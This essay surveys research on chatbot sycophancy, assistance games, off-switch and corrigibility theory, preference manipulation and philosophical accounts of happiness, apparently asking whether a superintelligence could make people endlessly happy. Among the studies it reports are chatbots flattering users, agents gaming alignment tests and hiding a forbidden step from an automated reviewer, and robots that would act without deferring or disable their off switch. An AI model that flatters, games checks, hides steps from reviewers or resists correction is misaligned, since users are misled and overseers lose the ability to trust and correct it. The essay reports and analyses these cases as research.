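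| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Making amends meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

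Yet people rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more inclined to return to it. They trusted the adviser less when told it was an AI rather than a human, but its flattery affected their view of the dispute just as much.

The experiments measured people's approval at the time and their intentions immediately afterwards, but not their later wellbeing. The ratings were not considered verdicts either, because participants gave them before learning that the researchers had fixed the chatbots' opinions in advance. The forum's judgement came from outsiders and may differ from what the person involved would conclude after thinking it over.

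A more serious weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live chats in an earlier version of the paper with the same title. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as the opposite of all three, so the second would have condemned even someone who had behaved well. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the second chatbot making people feel guilty, and some people who felt no need to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined disputes mostly avoid this last problem, because the forum had agreed on who was at fault, but the participants had no real relationship to lose.

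Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. That is a fair reason to leave those replies out, but the difficulty remains. It affects the finding about approval less. People preferred to be told they were right, including in disputes where outsiders had judged them wrong, and a reward model that predicted their ratings accurately would learn to score such replies higher.

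### Conversations that people approve of and later regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, rather than situations chosen by researchers. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The team used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways a conversation could weaken a user's judgement. It could leave the user with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to hand over decisions that should express their own values. In one common pattern, people asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and seemed to send them as written.

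Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those on software. These rates mostly measure risk rather than harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

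The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Among the smaller number of conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were still above average when users had come to believe something false, but well below average when they had acted or made judgements against their own values. Some of these users regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

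Of these studies, this one comes closest to separating approval from reflection. Someone who regrets a message has thought again and rates the conversation accordingly, while someone with a new false belief has no reason to think again and goes on approving. But the method partly produces this result, because the classifier recognised harmful actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The classifier also missed anyone who felt regret but never came back to say so. The study did not measure wellbeing, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

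Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour the same kind of answers as users did. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that weaken judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answer that one of Anthropic's reward models scored highest from larger and larger groups. Answers that weaken judgement were selected about as often from large groups as from small ones, so the model had little or no preference for or against them. Anthropic had trained this model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. It was therefore better than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't push the chatbot towards the better answers available.

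Later figures from Anthropic, which Simon Willison quoted on his weblog in May 2026, suggest that flattery is more common in some subjects than in others. A classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. These percentages aren't comparable with the 51 per cent from the Reddit posts, because the two studies counted different things. Developers can rarely check whether an answer about relationships or spirituality is right, and these subjects matter more to most people's happiness than software does.

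### Loneliness after four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, of how chatbot use affects people over time. The trial asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. The main measures were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

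By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average, and they also socialised slightly less. These changes are weak evidence about the effects of chatbots, because the trial had no group that went without one, and the season or the holidays might explain both. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. The chatbot may have made heavy users feel worse, or they may have used it more because they were already having a bad month.

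The random assignment supports firmer conclusions about the type of chatbot, though the effects were small. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those with either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than those with text. This advantage faded with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. The voices also led people to talk for longer, about six minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with a little over four with text, so comparing people at equal times leaves out part of the voice's effect. Still, the more appealing chatbot did not leave its users lonelier at ordinary levels of use, which is modest evidence against the fear that anything that makes a machine pleasant must also make it isolating.

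Conversations on personal topics left people slightly lonelier than conversations on topics they chose, but also less dependent on the chatbot. A developer who wanted to train a chatbot on "wellbeing" would have to decide whether loneliness or dependence mattered more. The trial measured parts of later wellbeing but did not compare them with users' ratings or collect users' judgments on reflection. It also did not vary how much the chatbot flattered people, so it cannot show whether training on approval made anyone lonelier.

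Other evidence is more encouraging. Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, even over short periods, and research suggesting that they may help to prevent suicide. But Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use that found no clear long-term benefit to psychological health or wellbeing. In one of them, by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed the chatbot's personal advice but were no better off. These findings may all be right, since a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without changing how they feel six months later.

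Approval is a popular signal for training chatbots partly because it is much easier to collect than data on users' later wellbeing. Developers can collect a click of approval within seconds and at almost no cost. They could in principle train a chatbot on how people feel in six months, but each measurement would take half a year and would reflect everything else that had happened to the person as well as the chatbot's influence.

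### Training the flattery out

If training can make a chatbot flatter people, different training should be able to make it stop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing methods and trying them on a small open model. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at general tasks.

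Each agent tried to raise its model's scores on three to five tests of the behaviour. A method's result on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so going from 60 to 80 out of 100 counted as one half. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and neglecting the others. For two tests with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, 0.3, while the ordinary average is 0.5. If any test showed no improvement, the overall score was zero.

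The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour but did not eliminate them. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large, but not when the agents worked on only one test. With several different tests, a model has fewer ways to score well without really changing its behaviour.

The agents also beat the best ideas of experienced human researchers on all seven problems for which the humans had proposed any. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

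These results are encouraging for failures like the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the results suggest that developers with several good tests can find a remedy quickly and with few resources. The scope of the remedy depends on what the tests cover. Chen and colleagues defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. Cheng and colleagues used a broader definition. For example, if a user writes that he thinks he did something wrong, a chatbot can flatter him by contradicting that belief and saying he did what was right for him. A model could become much firmer about facts and still flatter users in this way.

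The tests also measured how models behave, not how people felt about that behavior at the time, later or on reflection. Chen and colleagues chose these ten problems partly because public tests for them existed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that where such tests are missing and work is hard to check, AI systems doing research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither they nor humans notice, even without any intent to sabotage. Developers would then be confident that they had succeeded. It is extremely hard to check whether a person would, on reflection, endorse his life after decades with a machine's help.

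Even on problems with good tests, some agents cheated to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues found this in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, some built training data that imitated the test, and some concealed a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. METR likewise reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed focused mainly on how the evaluation was scoring them.

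### From chatbots to a superintelligence

Training on approval favours whatever people approve of. If they approve of hearing that they were right, a more capable system will be under the same pressure to tell them so, and it could flatter them more skilfully. GPT-4o's flattery was crude enough for testers to sense that something was off, and for OpenAI to withdraw it within days. A system that could predict exactly how much praise the father would believe, and mixed in some mild criticism for credibility, might get high ratings for years without anybody noticing the flattery.

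Greater ability could also narrow the gap between what people like and what is good for them. The disapproving chatbot in the live chats was only following an instruction to condemn. A wiser adviser might tell the father that he owed his son an apology and leave him grateful for it, as good friends sometimes do. So the chatbot studies don't show whether approval and wellbeing will move further apart as machines improve. That depends heavily on what developers reward, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use more than approval alone.

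These results also don't show that any chatbot has approval as its final goal. A chatbot may flatter people out of a habit it learned in training, without any plan to win approval. Such a habit is a nuisance that developers can reduce with further training. A superintelligence with approval as its final goal would have reason to look for every way of getting it, including ways that no chatbot has tried. How often chatbots flattered people in 2025 is very weak evidence of how likely such a machine is.

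The studies also covered short periods, whereas the claim is about endless happiness. The live chats lasted eight rounds and the trial four weeks, and none of the studies tracked the same people's first ratings, later wellbeing and considered verdicts. A study that did would be slow and expensive, but feasible with present chatbots. Its results would be harder to interpret if the machine had spent years influencing what its users wanted, because it might have partly shaped their considered verdicts.

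## Machines that learn what people want instead of being given a fixed goal

So far the household machine has pursued a target that somebody chose in advance, such as an evening score, a happy face or a click of approval. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and several colleagues propose that developers stop choosing such targets. Developers would instead build machines modeled on an assistance game, in which a machine tries to give people what they want while unsure what that is.

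### One request, six ways to serve it

"What people want" is vague, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six targets that a machine could follow. For most requests, the machine would do the same thing under all six, because a man who asks for tea usually means tea, wants it and isn't harmed by it. But the targets might lead to different actions if the father quarrels with his son about selling the house, then tells the machine to stop putting his son's calls through. The table applies each target to this request and gives a difficulty that Gabriel raises for it.

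| What the machine follows | What it does about the son's calls | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what he says | Blocks them all, including one from a hospital | Literal obedience can be disastrous, as King Midas found |
| Expressed intentions: what he means | Blocks calls about the house and puts emergencies through | He may intend something foolish or unkind |
| Revealed preferences: what his behaviour shows he prefers | Puts them through, because after past quarrels he always answered | People choose things that harm them, and those who have had little may settle for little |
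| Informed preferences: what he would want if he were rational and informed | Puts them through, because the son is worried about the stairs, not the money | Somebody must decide how to correct his preferences, and an informed person can still want something harmful |
| Interests: what is good for him | Works to reconcile the two men, whether or not he wants that | Other people have interests and rights too |
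| Values: what it morally ought to do, by his standards or society's | Lets him refuse the calls, but will not lie to the son about why | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel favours the last target, partly because moral principles can combine the others. John Stuart Mill held that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm somebody else. A machine that followed Mill would obey the father within limits that protected his son. Gabriel also argues that developers still face moral choices when a machine learns from people, because what people do doesn't determine what the machine ought to do. Developers must decide whose behaviour the machine learns from, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel.

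### Assistance games

Russell's group has worked mainly on preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the original assistance game, in which two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows her preferences, while the robot knows only how likely various possibilities are and revises its estimates as it watches her. The robot's goal is always to serve her, so if it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes her coffee but doesn't start wanting coffee itself.

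An earlier approach had a machine watch an expert and infer her goal, assuming that she did the task as well as she could for herself. The expert in an assistance game may do better by teaching the machine what she wants. Suppose a woman makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. If she considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips. The robot would infer that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

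### The off switch

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, as Bostrom's pi machine did. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason not to disable its off switch. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a human allow it or switch the robot off.

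Suppose the household machine is considering moving the father to a flat near his daughter. It thinks there is an even chance that the move would be worth +10 or −8 to him. Its options compare as follows:

- Moving him at once is worth 1 on average, because ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting him decide is worth 5, provided he knows which it would be. He allows the move if it is good and stops it if it is bad, and ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

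The machine gains 4 by asking because the person has information it needs, not because it values obedience for its own sake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks its action could be either good or bad for the human.

But the father may give the wrong answer. If he does so with probability e, he allows a good move with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Letting him decide is then worth ½ × 10(1 − e) − ½ × 8e, or 5 − 9e. This falls below 1, the value of acting at once, only when e exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent, so the machine would keep consulting him even if his answers were only slightly better than chance.

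That is reassuring, but the machine in this example is very unsure. The next table repeats the calculation for machines that are more confident.

| Chance the machine gives to the move being good | Value of acting at once | Value of letting a perfectly informed father decide | Error rate above which it acts without him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |

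A machine that is certain will defer only to someone who never errs.

The calculation assumes that the machine cares only about the father's good, that its probabilities are sensible, that asking him has no drawbacks, and that he is equally likely to err in either direction. It covers a single decision, and the father is the machine's only source of information about what he wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference therefore depends on both where a machine gets its information and how well it judges its own uncertainty.

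This matters a great deal for a superintelligence, which could read everything the father ever wrote and question everyone who knows him. As it learned more, his answers would add less, and it would move down the table. That would do little harm if it had understood him correctly, but if it had misunderstood him, it would be confidently wrong and no longer have a reason to ask.

### When the machine knows better

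A machine should not always defer, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not claim that it should. It would be irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch in the driverless car taking him to preschool. They also model a more competent person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. The robot defers to her if its uncertainty is large enough compared with her tendency to err. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

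Designers cannot solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible. A robot that exaggerates its uncertainty asks for guidance when it should act, or gives up on useful plans. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from, and a superintelligence would have an enormous number.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that the exceptions defeat the purpose of the design. In his example, a digital assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, which gives a 90 per cent chance that she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are perfectly reliable. If her answers are misleading more than about 1.2 per cent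 of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Neth thinks such answers are common because people lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves.

One reply is that the assistant is right not to ask, since a misleading answer can do more harm than good. Neth accepts this if the assistant's starting beliefs are reasonable. But Russell's group made the assistant uncertain about its goal because nobody can write down a correct one, and correct starting beliefs about what people want are presumably just as hard to write down. An assistant with strange starting beliefs might be so sure of a plan to stop climate change that it would act without asking and permanently turn the sky orange.

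Neth also doubts that real machines would meet the theorem's other conditions. A machine that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid information that could mislead it. The theorem requires the machine to be certain that it will revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory demands. No practical computer can do that in general, and a sensible machine would know it might fail.

Even a perfectly rational human may not get the last word if she and the machine know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has some code for deleting a woman's files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

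| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code without asking, which happens half the time, and asks her only about new code, her average payoff rises to 1.75.

The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine able to pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational human. But a superintelligence could hardly tell the father everything it had observed, and they find that limited communication can make a machine defer less than it would with none. Giving the human more information can also make the machine defer less.

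Some researchers therefore want a machine's deference not to depend on what the human knows. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a proof that a small set of separate rewards makes a machine accept correction in a one-round version of this game. The proof's definitions cover truthfulness and keeping actions reversible. This approach may well be safer, but developers would again have to write goals down correctly, although these goals are much narrower than human happiness.

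### What behaviour can reveal

A machine that asks and watches must also interpret what people say and do. Suppose the father pours a second whisky every evening and complains about it every morning. He may enjoy whisky and complain out of habit, or he may want to drink less and lack the willpower at night.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what he wants, and a planner, which turns his wants into actions and includes all his biases and mistakes. The two researchers prove that any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, and a machine can observe only the behaviour. Watching him for longer does not help, because the proof holds even if the machine can already predict everything he will do.

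Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The father wants nothing at all, and merely happens to behave as he does.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- He wants the opposite of everything he does, and always picks the worst option.

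Any sensible account of what the father wants and how he reasons has an equally simple counterpart that reverses both. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they cannot prove it, that the sensible account is more complicated than some absurd ones because it has to describe human error in detail. It would have to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Asking the father what he wants doesn't avoid the problem, because his answers are also behaviour that has to be interpreted, and he has tapped nine out of politeness before.

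People nevertheless understand one another fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake, and hope that a few such "normative assumptions" would be enough for a machine to learn what people want. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that no longer requires the human to be rational, though the machine still needs some idea of how the human errs.

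Language models have probably learned many of these shared assumptions from human writing, as Heylighen argues they have learned unstated values. A model given a description of the father's evenings and mornings would probably infer that he wanted to drink less. So the theorem is less of an obstacle in everyday cases than it seemed in 2017, but it still matters in unusual ones. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and a machine would have to extend them to choices nobody has yet faced.

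### Machines that change what people want

The original assistance game also treats a person's preferences as fixed. Neth notes that just proposing a plan to someone might change what they want, and that an assistant could have an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy. An off switch would not solve this problem, because a person whose preferences have changed to suit the machine has no reason to turn it off.

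Suppose the father likes to spend his evenings with friends, and the machine can arrange a good evening with them 60 per cent of the time. If he wanted television instead, it could find something he enjoys 95 per cent of the time. The machine would satisfy his preferences more often if it coaxed him towards television over a year. His evenings would then be better by his new preferences but worse by the ones he started with.

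Micah Carroll, Russell and others analysed this problem in a 2024 paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They found that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not truly want. One remedy is to judge the machine by the preferences the father started with, but that would hold him to tastes he might be glad to outgrow. The paper compares eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change, and each either allows objectionable influence or makes the machine too cautious.

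Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine manipulates a person when it pushes him into situations where he does a poor job of getting what he wants. Offering the father a contract after his second whisky would count. This test is useful, but it works only if the machine has learned what he wants, and a machine that slowly changed his tastes might pass it. Banning all influence would go too far, since a friend who drags him along to a choir may change his preferences as much as the machine does. How the change comes about seems to be what matters, and a measure of satisfied preferences leaves that out.

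The greatest risk in seeking endless satisfaction is that the easiest way to satisfy people is to get them to want less. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities and little hope may come to accept deprivation. A machine could deliberately cause the same resignation, and everyone would report that they had what they wanted.

### Whether preferences are the right target

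Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two colleagues reject preferences as the target altogether in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also from 2024. They argue that preferences do not capture the full content of a person's values, and that no common scale may exist for comparing some values. The father may be unable to say how much independence he would give up for less pain because there is no exact amount to discover. (Whether getting what he wants would make his life good is a separate question.)

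"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that a machine follow standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate. Nurses already work roughly this way. A good nurse respects a patient's refusals, turns down some requests and does not try to satisfy as many of the patient's preferences as possible.

A defender of preferences could reply that the negotiation still depends on them, because people will argue for the standards they prefer. This is partly true, but asking people how nurses should behave is quite different from giving each patient whatever he wants. The proposal looks weaker for a superintelligence than for a chatbot, because standards of nursing grew out of long experience with nurses, and nobody has experience with a machine that can redesign cities or moods.

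### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Yudkowsky made the most ambitious proposal of this kind, called coherent extrapolated volition. A machine would extrapolate from people's present wishes to predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where different people's predicted wishes cohere, or largely agree.

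He wanted to leave room for moral progress. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their values, it might have preserved slavery forever, and people today may be making equally serious mistakes. He also wanted to avoid a fight over the machine. If its programmers gave it their own values, everyone else would have a reason to take it from them.

The main difficulty is that the many ways to extrapolate may lead to different wishes. If the father first learns that his son once lied to him about a debt, he may distrust everything else he hears about his son. If he instead learns first that his son has rung the doctor every week to ask after him, he may forgive the lie. The same facts could leave him with different settled wishes, depending on the order he learned them in.

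There is some small-scale evidence of this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a puzzle about choosing between risks, then argued for one of the answers, and some people changed their minds. A machine that predicts what the father would think after ten thousand hours of argument has to choose who argues with him and in what order, and he cannot make that choice for it unless he has already made up his mind.

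Philosophers also disagree about what counts as thinking better. Gabriel contrasts Hume's view, that a rational and fully informed person could still have any aim, with the view of Immanuel Kant and Parfit that reason also requires worthwhile aims. For example, a man might spend his life counting blades of grass, neglecting his health and friendships. On Hume's view, extrapolation might only make him want a quicker way to count, while on Kant and Parfit's view a more rational version of him would stop.

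Requiring coherence is a partial answer. The machine could extrapolate in many different ways and act only where nearly all the extrapolations agreed. They would probably agree that the father should be free of nerve pain. They would agree on much less about how he should spend the next thousand years, so the machine would leave most of that question open. He might also ask why he should live by the wishes of a wiser man he has never met, even if he would become that man.

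### Humans who serve ants

All these proposals assume that human wishes, properly understood, can guide a far more intelligent machine. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, doubts this. He sets aside the technical difficulties and asks what success would look like if a superintelligence exceeded people as far as people exceed ants. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans do what ants want, as ants understand it, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of the humans who serve them.

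The first humans build bridges and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, these humans cannot help, because their tasks never included studying disease. Other humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters, drop them beside the colonies and spear them. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they cannot understand what an anteater farm is.

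Rules that might prevent such abuses also prevent much of the help. Humans who are allowed only to give information cannot explain infection to an ant. Humans who are allowed to act only in ways an ant would recognise can lead a sick ant away from its colony, but cannot use an antifungal treatment. In another memoir, humans treat the ant hill as sacred and use the resources of other planets to defend it. The ants stay on Earth, though they might have liked to settle elsewhere in slightly different hills.

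The last memoir is the closest to assistance games and extrapolated volition. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences studies the ants to work out what they would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer is not sure the question is meaningful, because an ant able to understand the offer would have to be something other than an ant.

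The analogy may exaggerate the gap, since people have language and science and can keep learning. Conitzer considers whether people could always follow a superintelligence with enough effort and help, but he sees no reason to be confident that they could. He notes that after a century, people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics. He also accepts that many researchers have a more modest kind of AI in mind, and that their methods may be valuable for it.

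People can also judge some results without understanding how a machine produced them. The father can tell that his pain is gone without knowing any chemistry, so human concepts may be good enough to guide a machine that removes familiar miseries. They are a much poorer guide to possibilities such as new emotions or minds that merge and divide, and endless happiness may depend on these.

Conitzer suggests that the Council might eventually decide just to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. That goal would reflect the Council's view of what is good for ants more than anything the ants had asked for. If human wishes gave a superintelligence too little guidance, it might settle on the same goal for people and maximise their happiness even though they had never chosen that goal.

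## Whether happiness is all that people want

A superintelligence that tried to maximise people's happiness would assume that happiness is what is good for them. Suppose the household machine could give the father any experience for the rest of his life. He would feel wonderful, but philosophers disagree about whether he would be living well.

The word "happiness" can hide this disagreement because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it has two senses. It can mean a state of mind or a life that goes well for the person living it, which philosophers usually call wellbeing. The dispute is over whether wellbeing consists of anything besides a pleasant state of mind.

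### The case for hedonism

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham called pleasure "the only good". *The Experience Machine*, from the University of Notre Dame course God and the Good Life, sketches his reasoning that whatever people enjoy, from holidays to pizza, seems worth having because it causes pleasure. If a man is asked why it is good for him to play chess with a neighbour, he may say that it gets him out of the house. If he is asked why that is good, he will probably end by saying that he enjoys it. Nobody needs a further reason to want enjoyment. If someone has friends, learning and success but takes no pleasure in any of them, we usually think they need medical help.

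Hedonism also explains why some events seem to make no difference to a person. If a stranger in another country dislikes the father's photograph and never mentions it, the father does not seem worse off. Hedonists accept that outside events matter, but only through their effects on experience. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a Nobel Prize improves the winner's life because it causes pleasure.

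Ordinary opinion gives hedonists some support. In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) tested how people use terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life", and found that people apply all of them based far more on a person's state of mind than on outside conditions. This falls short of hedonism, because outside conditions still matter somewhat. In an earlier study by Haybron, which the blog post *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* describes, people considered a man who believed his life was going well when it was going catastrophically badly. They called him happy but said he lacked wellbeing.

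An old objection to hedonism is that, if pleasures can be added up, a long enough life of faint pleasure is better than the best human life. Kraut (2024) discusses a creature he calls McTaggart's oyster, after the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. It feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but it lives for an extremely long time. If the best human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year for 80 years, its total is 8,000. An oyster that gains a hundredth of a unit a year overtakes it after 800,000 years. Anyone who hopes for endless happiness should find this uncomfortable, because adding years is an easy way to raise the total without making any year better.

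John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by ranking some pleasures above others in quality. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought this only raised new questions, such as whether enough of a lower pleasure could outweigh a higher one. He also doubted that the total amount of happiness in a life is all we care about. A life whose three stages contain 4, 6 and 8 units of happiness has the same total as one with 8, 6 and 4, yet most people would choose the rising life for themselves or their children. Nozick thought they would even give up some happiness to get it.

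### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick's best-known objection is a thought experiment. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine floating in a tank while a device stimulates their brains through electrodes, so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose their experiences in advance from a large library, and come out briefly every two years to choose more. Inside, they believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them.

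Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug into his experience machine, and he gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and a body floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with something deeper than a world that people have made.

Nozick then imagined machines that would supply what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine would make you brave and kind before you plugged in, and a result machine would produce whatever effects you would have had on the world. He thought these would still leave something out, because they would live our lives for us.

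In 1989 he retold the story with a lifelong machine provided by friendly beings from another galaxy. He also added a case without a machine. Few parents would wish their child a contented life that rested entirely on undetected deception, with friends who secretly sneer at her work and a husband who is unfaithful. The father's forged letters are a small example of such deception. A hedonist has to hold that, if the deception never affects how the child feels, she is as well off as she would be with real friends and a faithful husband.

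Even if everyone refused the machine, hedonism could still be true, because people can want things that do them no good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, most people care about living in reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it is good for them. Nozick went beyond people's preferences and held that contact with reality matters "whether or not we desire it".

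Philosophers mostly agree with him. *Survey Results*, from the 2020 PhilPapers survey, reports that 77 per cent of the 1,642 people who answered this question said they would not enter the machine and 13 per cent said they would. PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* expresses some regret about the wording, since what a philosopher would do may differ from what it is rational to do.

### Whether people merely prefer what they already have

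The inference fails if something else explains the refusals better. Psychologists have found that people often show status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are even when a change would benefit them. Readers of Nozick's story believe they are already living in reality, so plugging in would mean giving up everything familiar.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the case. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that his participants were undergraduates with no previous exposure to philosophy. They imagined a man telling them that their whole life had been a computer program. *A response to experience machine* (2022) reproduces part of the text, in which the man apologises because somebody else was supposed to be connected. The participants could "remain connected to this machine", with their memory of the conversation removed, or go back to their real life.

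When the text did not describe real life, 54 per cent of the students chose to go back to it. When it described life in a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent did, and when it described the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did. Each version had about 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is about one student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 per cent as the general result for the reversed case, but it comes only from the prison version.

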